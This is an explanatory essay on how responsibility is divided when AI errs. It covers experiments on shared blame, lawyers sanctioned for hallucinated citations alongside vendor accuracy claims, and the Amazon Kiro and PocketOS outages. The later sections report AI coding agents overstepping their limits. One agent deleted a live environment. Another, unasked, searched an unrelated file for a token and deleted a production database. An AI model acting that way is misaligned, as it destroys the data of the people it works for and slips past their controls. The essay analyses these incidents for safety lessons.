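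Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to plan work and make decisions without asking anyone. In the second study, participants used similar sliders to compare the two members' autonomy. The employee averaged about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a person. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. The researchers also tested whether working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and whether people excuse an AI because they think it lacks a mind, but neither explained the effect.

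The evidence that perceived autonomy affects blame is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have decided that the employee was to blame and then rated the employee as more autonomous to fit that judgment. The researchers also didn't vary the AI's autonomy. A stronger test, which Nyilasy and colleagues suggest for future research, would give the AI broad authority in some stories and bind the employee to a strict procedure.

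They also treat the extra responsibility as unjustified, because the story gave no reason to blame either member and an even split would have been fair. But a reader could reasonably assume that a bank pairs an employee with an AI so that the employee can check its work, and has no similar reason to assume that one of two colleagues supervises the other. Participants may have sensibly guessed that the employee was the supervisor. That guess could still be unfair to a real bank employee who had the authority to overrule the AI but no time to examine its decisions.

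All four studies used imagined mistakes in bank lending, and they measured what participants said, not whether they would report an error or punish a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies by publishing their planned analysis in advance. This makes it harder to rule out that they chose the analysis to suit the data, though the effect recurred in all four. The sliders also left out the bank and the company that built the AI, so a participant who thought the bank had set up a bad process could not say so. This limits how far the results apply to a case like Uber's.

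### Why other studies find more blame for the machine

Other research suggests the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues, citing a 2024 review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, report that people blame an AI more than a person for the same error. Awad and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Malle and others suggesting that people may blame a robot more than a human for the same decision in the same situation.

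These findings may be compatible, because the studies tested different situations. Comparing a robot with a human who makes the same decision shows which one people judge more harshly. When a person and a machine work together, people also have to decide whose job it was to catch the mistake. Someone could consistently blame a robot acting alone more than a human acting alone, and also blame a human supervisor more than the robot being supervised. The bail surveys by Lima and colleagues, which found about equal blame for people and AI, also compared agents doing the same job separately.

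The two experiments on shared work also differ from each other. Awad and colleagues told participants exactly what each driver had done and let them rate each one separately, so a participant could blame both heavily. In the bank studies, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and every point of responsibility given to the employee was taken from the AI. The bank studies therefore show how people divide responsibility when they lack the facts, and may not predict how they would divide it after a full investigation.

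Nyilasy and colleagues advise employers to make clear who can override an AI and to log its recommendations. An auditor could at least use the log to see whether the mistake began with the AI or the employee, which the participants had to guess.

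## Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

Employers can leave it unclear who answers for an AI's mistakes, but courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such errors, describes the case as a landmark.

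Lawyers call invented citations hallucinations. Legal research companies soon offered AI products that were supposed to avoid them, and some told lawyers that their products did not hallucinate at all. Courts have continued to penalise the lawyers when those products make mistakes.

### What the vendors promised

The vendors relied on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG tool first searches a legal database for documents related to the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The search is meant to prevent errors a model might make on its own, such as giving the wrong year for an obscure case because its training data contained little about it.

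In the June 2026 LLRX article *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, used archived web pages to trace the vendors' claims.

| Vendor and product | Early wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, Lexis+ AI | "linked hallucination-free legal citations" | "Trustworthy" citations; newer products reduce hallucinations |
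| Casetext, CoCounsel | "does not make up facts" | Reduces or minimises hallucinations, under its new owner Thomson Reuters |
| vLex, Vincent AI | Uses its own library "to ensure only real cases and materials are referenced" | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" | Claim apparently not repeated, though the 2023 post is still online |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free" | Phrase dropped, though the company still implies it |

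LexisNexis made its claim when it launched Lexis+ AI in 2023 and defended the claim in a blog post the next spring. It has since changed "Hallucination-Free" in the post's title to "Trustworthy" and deleted the opening paragraph, which repeated the claim. The old title still appears in the web address and in the Australian version of the post.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was less consistent. It told customers in 2023 that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content, but in the same document it advised lawyers to check the sources and treat the answer as a starting point. Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, another early vendor, had ever promised error-free output. Harvey published a benchmark of its hallucination rate in October 2024. Legora also seems to have been careful, though few of its old pages survive.

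Most of the main vendors had overclaimed, but they were more cautious than Charlotin had expected. He had thought he would find that vendors promised perfection and then retreated. The LLRX article covers only written marketing, and Charlotin suspects that salespeople and trainers promised more.

"Trust but verify" is easier to defend than "hallucination-free", but it doesn't tell lawyers roughly how often the tool is wrong, which they need to know to decide how long to spend checking. LexisNexis now markets its products on trust more generally. In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, its general counsel, Smyth (2026), argued that lawyers should ask which AI they can trust in court, not which is most capable.

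### A real case can still be the wrong case

According to the 2024 post, LexisNexis was promising only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that the tool would be perfect. In the narrow sense, this means that each link leads to a real document. But a lawyer could easily take it to mean that the answer is right and that the linked case supports it.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, show how much the two readings can differ. They asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named and linked to a real case, but another judge had written the opinion, which was unpublished and hardly notable. The citation was free of hallucination only in the narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

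Two Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" differently. One seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while the other used it for any plausible answer that was completely false.

A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but to discover that a real case doesn't support an argument, the lawyer has to read it, check whether it is still good law, and compare it with the tool's description. Magesh and colleagues think the second kind of error may be more dangerous because it is harder to spot. A link to a real case may also make the answer look as if it has already been checked.

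### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues tested three tools in the spring of 2024, along with GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad after seeing the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular place or time, such as whether a court had since overturned a case. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

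The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona* would count as a hallucination, because that case is about police interrogation. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond, missed the point or gave correct information without a source. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85% of them.

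| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so searching a database did help. But Practical Law's low rate is misleading, because the tool could search only in-house articles and often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Practical Law.

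Some of the errors would have been embarrassing in court. Westlaw's tool reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

According to the LLRX article, the vendors objected to the study but could not dispute that their products sometimes hallucinated. The exact rates are more debatable. An answer failed if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw's long answers at a disadvantage. A quarter of the questions either had a false premise or asked for facts that language models were known to get wrong. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, and they also hallucinated often on ordinary research questions.

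### How much the tools have improved

These results are for products from early 2024. Charlotin calls the study "very nice" but outdated, and describes people who still use it against vendors in 2026 as "foolish and cringe". He says today's tools are much better, whether they come from legal vendors or not, but gives no new error rate. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current products, so it is hard to say how much better the tools are.

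Court decisions offer indirect evidence. Charlotin's database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 23 November it had 117 for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. Cases fell even though lawyers seem to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

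Other explanations are possible. Lawyers may have started checking more carefully after the publicity. Courts can take a year to rule on a bad filing, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Judges may also notice an invented case more easily than a real one described wrongly, so the count could fall faster than the errors do.

Even a large improvement in a tool's accuracy would leave some risk of error in a long brief. If a brief has 30 citations and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the brief has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. Cutting the error rate per citation to 0.1% would lower that chance to about 3%.

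### Lawyers who believed the promise

One lawyer who filed invented material had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about fake cases. Eve, a company that sells a tool for drafting court documents, then gave several presentations at the lawyer's firm. The lawyer told the court that Eve had promised "safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations" during its training sessions. Eve's website advertised its approach as "Trust but Verify".

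If the account is accurate, Eve promised only to make errors rarer, the kind of wording most vendors have since adopted. The lawyer apparently still felt safe enough to file without a proper check. This is only one case, but it suggests that more careful wording may not change much if the rest of the presentation is reassuring.

Another party relied on Lexis+ AI and quoted LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" paragraph to the court, calling it an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered the lawyer to tell the bar. Charlotin, who describes both cases in the LLRX article, doesn't say whether the lawyer read the promise before filing or looked for it afterwards as an excuse.

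Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name specific legal products when they explain such errors. They are sometimes wrong about the cause. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer named Chang who first blamed over-reliance on a Westlaw research tool. He later realised that he had pasted his draft into a ChatGPT legal tool to improve the writing, and that the tool had altered his citations.

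Many lawyers also use several tools at once, and a vendor's promise about its own product can't cover what happens to the text in another company's tool. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025, the lawyers had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The court ordered their two firms to pay $31,100, according to Charlotin's database.

### Why the signer can't pass on the duty to check

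In US federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Judge Kearney explained in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026) that Rule 11 does not ban AI, and that a lawyer can break the rule through negligence alone.

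The duty can't be delegated, mainly because of what the signature means. In a 1989 decision that Kearney quotes, the US Supreme Court held that a signer states both that the filing is sound and that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Assurances from an assistant or a vendor can't make that statement true. Kearney wrote that the duty applies regardless of "workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation".

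There is also a practical reason, which is that the judge and the opposing lawyers rely on the signature and have to read the cases themselves if the signer hasn't. In terms of the checking formula, most of the loss from a missed error falls on people other than the lawyer who skipped the check, and a fine shifts some of it back to that lawyer.

A lawyer can usually meet this duty by opening the cited case and reading it, without knowing anything about how the AI works. A Patriot crew, by contrast, had about a minute and no good second source of information. The difference matters because one of the conditions Porter and colleagues set for holding someone responsible is that the duty is achievable. Checking is harder for a lawyer when a colleague sends the brief shortly before the deadline.

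Lawyers disagree more about how much to check than about whether to check. In a 2024 opinion, the American Bar Association's ethics committee accepted that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That would let a lawyer check less as tools improve. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told lawyers in *United States v. Farris* (2026) to examine "the accuracy of every citation" they present, whatever tool they use. A lawyer in that court who checks only a sample would be taking a risk, even with a very good tool.

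Rule 11 applies to those who sign court filings, which vendors do not do. A customer misled by a vendor would need another claim, such as breach of contract or false advertising, which California alleged against Tesla over its product names.

### How courts divide the blame within a legal team

In *Farris*, the court had appointed Steven Howe to handle a drug offender's appeal at public expense. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief, and Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that the cited sources were real but that three quotations did not appear in them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had in fact upheld that sentence.

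Howe accepted full responsibility. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never faced discipline in a 40-year career. The Sixth Circuit, citing Magesh and colleagues, replied that lawyers should know how a technology can go wrong before they use it, even when it comes from a trusted legal provider. It also faulted him for leaving supervision of the AI's work to "staff". The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Nobody else in the office faced a penalty. The client, John Farris, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

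In *Lifetime Well*, three people could have caught the errors. A newly hired law clerk at a New York firm researched a motion, mainly with Lexis+ AI and Protégé, another LexisNexis product. Yen-Yi Anderson, the lead lawyer, asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and then signed without checking them. Jeffrey Goldin, the local Pennsylvania lawyer required by the court's rules, signed without reading the cases. At least eight citations were wrong. Kearney called them fake, but he described quotations that did not exist and cases that did not support the argument or came from the wrong jurisdiction. The narrow promise that the linked case exists would not have prevented such errors.

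Anderson argued that it was reasonable to rely on a recent law graduate's assurances. She fired the clerk but did not correct the motion after the opposing side pointed out a false quotation. When the judge demanded an explanation, the clerk supplied a spreadsheet about the cases, which the firm ran through AI detectors. Kearney found no sign that Anderson had read the cases even then. He ordered her to pay $4,000 of her own money. Goldin, who had admitted his error and taken a course on AI, paid nothing but had to publicise the ruling among other lawyers.

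The clerk came closer than the lawyers to being a moral crumple zone. The clerk deserved some of the blame for using AI without telling the firm and wrongly vouching for the citations. But the lawyers had the authority to stop the filing, and it was the clerk who lost a job. Kearney said that firing the clerk instead of correcting the motion reflected "a misallocation of responsibility".

In a Kansas patent case, one lawyer put ChatGPT's false citations into the briefs, and his colleagues did not know. The judge still found that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to check, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. Superiors had ordered Doell, a more junior lawyer on the team, not to carry out a "substantive review" of his colleague's section. The judge called Doell's position "untenable" but noted that he had helped draft the documents and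 would have found the problem with a reasonable inquiry. The judge fined four other lawyers a total of $12,000, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

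Judges in these cases held every signer to the same duty but adjusted the penalty to what each had done and how each responded. This is a sensible compromise for local counsel. If receiving a brief late excused the breach, lead lawyers could send every brief late, but ignoring the delay when setting the penalty would treat someone who had an hour to check the same as someone who had a month.

A firm's precautions may help the firm more than the lawyer. In a separate case, Delaware's Chancery Court fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes what appears to be the same lawyer, who led the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm also had rules for using AI and had trained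 over 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that some quotations did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the brief claimed about the cases.

### What Charlotin's database counts

By 23 November 2026 the database listed 2,334 cases, up from 1,455 in mid-May. Many of the cases don't involve lawyers, though news reports often use such totals to show how badly lawyers misuse AI. When Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, it contained 1,492 US cases. In 885 of these, the person at fault was representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The number involving US lawyers still rose quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

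Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment. Of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. These sums, which include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, have a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

The database includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge had to rule. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the total doesn't give an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

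The data are also of little use for comparing products. In about four out of five entries involving US lawyers, the tool is unidentified or the court only implied that someone had used AI. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Without knowing how many lawyers use each kind of tool, nobody can tell from these counts whether the specialist tools are safer.

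Invented citations have also reached legal databases, because judges quote them in their rulings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw now adds a note to such rulings within a day or two, warning that the citations are unverified and probably came from a party's AI tool. Westlaw provides no links for these citations.

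## Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS: two disputes over who caused the damage

A lawyer signs a court filing, so the judge knows whom to hold responsible for it. No similar rule covers coding agents, which write software and can run commands on a company's servers. When an agent deletes something important, the blame could fall on the engineer using it, the engineer's employer, the companies that built the agent and its model, or the company that stores the data.

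In December 2025 an Amazon service failed after the company's own agent had worked on it, and Amazon blamed the user. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, and the founder mostly blamed his suppliers. Engineers call the live system that customers use "production" and a separate copy for testing "staging".

### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

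Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. It uses Kiro internally and sells it by subscription. In mid-December, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, went down for about 13 hours in mainland China.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. They said engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). An environment is the servers and settings that a program runs on. Engineers often delete and recreate test environments to clear a fault, but doing this to a live one cuts off its users. GeekWire reported that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable"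 and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions for a person or program. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and argued in its public rebuttal that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told CRN that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default Kiro requests authorization before taking any (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

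This reply conflates an agent's permissions, which determine what it can do, with a confirmation step, which determines whether a person has to agree first. Broad permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why the request for authorization failed to prevent it. The engineer may have approved a request from Kiro, someone may have turned the requests off, or they may not have worked. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

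The Financial Times had reported at least two outages involving AI tools, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* names Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant, alongside Kiro. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon was disputing only which division had the problem.

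After the December outage, AWS began requiring engineers to get a colleague's approval before accessing production. It also added training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*.

| | What the people involved believed | Documents and default settings | Who could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Someone expected the engineer's access to be narrower | Users choose which actions Kiro can take | Whoever set up the role, or AWS by auditing it |
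| Confirmations | Unknown, though engineers reportedly let Kiro work unattended | Kiro asks before every action | The engineer, or AWS by requiring a second approval |
| Backups | Unknown | Not public | Unknown |

### The documents about Amazon's retail site

The argument started again in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. An internal document written for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times for this, which saw both versions of the document. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet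 fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied a report, repeated by Tom's Hardware, that senior engineers now had to approve AI-assisted changes.

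These documents are about the retail site, so they don't establish what went wrong with Kiro. They do show that a senior Amazon manager thought the company's safeguards were incomplete while it was pressing its engineers to use AI. Leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption. One Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people were coming to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous engineer's view, but a company should expect some of this if it measures how much its staff use a tool and not how well they check its output.

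### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and keeping track of vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The fullest account is founder Jer Crane's post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

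The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). For this it needed an API token, a kind of password that a program sends with its commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

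The agent then sent Railway a single command, *volumeDelete*, with the identifier of a volume that held production data. Railway's system validated the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane said this took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS had set up were stored in the same volume and seemed to be gone too. The newest copy the company could find was three months old.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and helped its customers rebuild the missing months from payment records, calendars and emails.

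On Sunday, Railway recovered the data from separate copies it keeps for disasters. Cooper told Leib that this took 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). That figure excludes the previous two days, although Cooper had already replied to Crane on X by the time of Saturday's post.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". He also mentioned that Railway had promoted a product for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the incident. Other sources give different dates. Leib implies that it was Saturday 25 April, and a news story reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) has "Friday, April 25, 2026", although 25 April was a Saturday.

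### What Crane, his critics and Railway blamed

Crane complained that Cursor advertised protection that didn't work. He quoted Cursor's claim in its documentation that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might alter or destroy production environments, and pointed to its advice that a human should approve sensitive operations. In December 2025 a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. On Railway's forum, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the user document8n understood that PocketOS's agent had been in this mode, but Crane didn't say so in his post. He also didn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which matters a great deal for judging Cursor's share of the blame.

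PocketOS had also relied on written rules. One forbade destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a "confession" that cited this rule. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company, though any engineer would have understood its point. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that something outside the model has to enforce the limits.

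He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted production data without requiring confirmation. Railway also gave its tokens full permissions and kept backups in the same place as the data they were meant to protect.

Critics replied that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, hadn't found out what the token could do, and had no recent backup outside Railway. One critic accused Crane of blaming everything except PocketOS. Crane answered by asking whether an accident is your fault "if you pay for car airbags and they don't deploy because they don't exist". He did admit one mistake, keeping a production key on the company's computer, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*.

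The airbag comparison works better for Cursor's guardrails than for Railway's backups. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane called this sentence "buried", but other customers had found it or learned the same thing from experience. In the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny had worried about wiping production by accident "only to discover backups are gone too". Another user suggested keeping a copy elsewhere, which PocketOS could have done without knowing anything about AI.

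Railway admitted part of the fault in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Volumes deleted through its website could be recovered for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway added the delay to that route and also postponed the deletion of backups. It said the backups had only looked unavailable. It also promised to make it clearer what each token can access.

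The two sides still disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had ended up with the broadest, though he conceded that the process for creating a token made this the easy choice. Both seem to overstate their case. A token limited to staging couldn't have affected production, but Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token that allows only domain changes. If PocketOS needed the token for production domains, a narrower one might still have been able to delete the production disk.

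| | What the parties believed | Documents and default settings | Who could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Crane didn't know that a token made for domains could delete data | Railway offered several kinds of token but didn't make the choice clear | PocketOS, by keeping the token off the computer; Railway, by offering a token for domains only |
| Confirmations | Crane thought Cursor's guardrails protected him; Cooper said the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" | Cursor advertised guardrails; Railway's website had a 48-hour delay and its API had none | Cursor, by blocking the command; PocketOS, by approving commands by hand; Railway, by delaying every deletion |
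| Backups | PocketOS relied on Railway's backups | Wiping a volume deletes all backups | PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere; Railway, by storing customers' backups separately |

Cooper was wrong about his own company's product, so the false beliefs weren't all on the customer's side.

### Was it purely human error?

Amazon argues that the engineer should not have had those permissions, and that Kiro could not have caused the outage without them. The same argument would clear the agent of blame at PocketOS, where Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything.

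Missing permissions would indeed have prevented both losses, and fixing permissions may well be the cheapest remedy. But it doesn't follow that the agent made no difference. The chance of a loss is roughly

P(excessive access) × P(harmful action, given that access)

Amazon's point that any tool or person could have caused the same outage shows that the risk exists without AI, but not that AI leaves it unchanged. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer with excessive access wrongly deletes a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same access does so once in 1,000. The misconfigured role would then be ten times as dangerous per task when the agent uses it. Amazon has published no real figures, so its claim that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" is unsupported.

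The comparison with "any developer tool" also overlooks how the deletion was chosen. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote the deletion into it. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro itself chose deletion from several ways of fixing the problem. Amazon hasn't explained whether the engineer approved that choice.

The term "user error" also doesn't identify the user. One person may have run Kiro, another may have set up the role, and managers had allowed access to production without a second approval. Amazon built the tool, deployed it and employed the person using it, so all of these were in some sense Amazon's decisions. Its remedy, mandatory peer review, changed the company's procedure and not just one engineer's behaviour. In its March statement, Amazon also accepted that a user's error had done more damage than its systems should have allowed.

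*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) accuses Amazon of defending its AI's reputation at the expense of its engineers. Quinn writes a caustic newsletter about AWS and admits he hasn't used Kiro at scale. He has a point about the incentives, since AWS doesn't usually publish rebuttals about small outages, and it sells Kiro to customers who might be put off. The unnamed engineer resembles a moral crumple zone in that Amazon's explanation protects the product. But if the engineer knowingly approved the deletion of a live environment, some of the blame is fair.

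### Was it the AI's error?

The case for blaming the agent is stronger at PocketOS than at Amazon because more is known about the PocketOS incident. Even Railway accepts that nobody told the agent to delete a database. A login problem in staging did not justify deleting a disk or searching an unrelated file for a password. An engineer who did this would have made a serious mistake. Crane had also paid for what he considered the best model available so that he wouldn't have to worry about the agent's quality.

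This explains why the deletion happened, but not why it did so much damage. The same command from a faulty script or a tired employee would also have removed the data at once and made the backups seem to disappear. tlonny had feared that kind of accident, with no AI involved. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the API, the agent would still have made the same bad choice, but PocketOS would probably have lost only about an hour of work.

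"AI error" also doesn't identify anyone who could fix the problem or pay for it. As Porter and colleagues point out, an AI system has no duties, so the responsibility has to go to a company. It could be Anthropic, which trained the model, or Cursor, which gave the model its instructions and its ability to run commands. Crane put off deciding how to divide responsibility between the two. Shortly after the recovery, Tom's Hardware could find no public statement from either company (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

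Incident databases can make a single cause look more settled than it is. In the AI Incident Database's entry on the Amazon outage, *Incident 1442* (2026), software listed "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause of the risk, although the description above it includes Amazon's denial. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* includes an AI-written explanation that attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and omits the token and the missing delay. Estimates of how often AI causes accidents that are based on such entries therefore partly reflect how the form was designed.

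In a third case, the person who lost the data blamed himself. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. Nolan reports that Grigorev got his data back with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. The facts are similar to those at PocketOS, but a company selling an agent, a customer facing angry clients and an engineer writing up a lesson for other engineers each have reasons to tell such a story differently.

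### Permissions, confirmations and delays as a division of roles

Software settings can enforce how roles are divided between people and agents. An agent without permission to delete can't do so, even if it concludes that deleting something is the best way to fix a fault. A confirmation step leaves the final decision to a person, and a delay gives a person time to reverse it.

Confirmations are the weakest of the three if the agent asks too often. Suppose it runs 200 commands a day and one in 20,000 would destroy something valuable. An operator who has to approve every command will see a dangerous one about once in 100 working days, among 20,000 harmless ones. This is the dull monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and some programmers tell the agent to stop asking. If only deletions need approval, and one command in 500 is a deletion, the operator gets about 40 requests in the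 same 100 days, one of them dangerous, which is few enough for someone to realistically read.

It matters which company's system asks for confirmation. PocketOS's agent deleted the disk with a general-purpose command for sending web requests, so Cursor would have had to recognise this request as a deletion. Railway's system had already identified it as one. Crane therefore wanted the company that carries out a destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Some programmers objected that an API exists for programs, with nobody there to type "DELETE". Confirmation by text message would solve that problem, but it would also delay every legitimate script that deletes old data at night.

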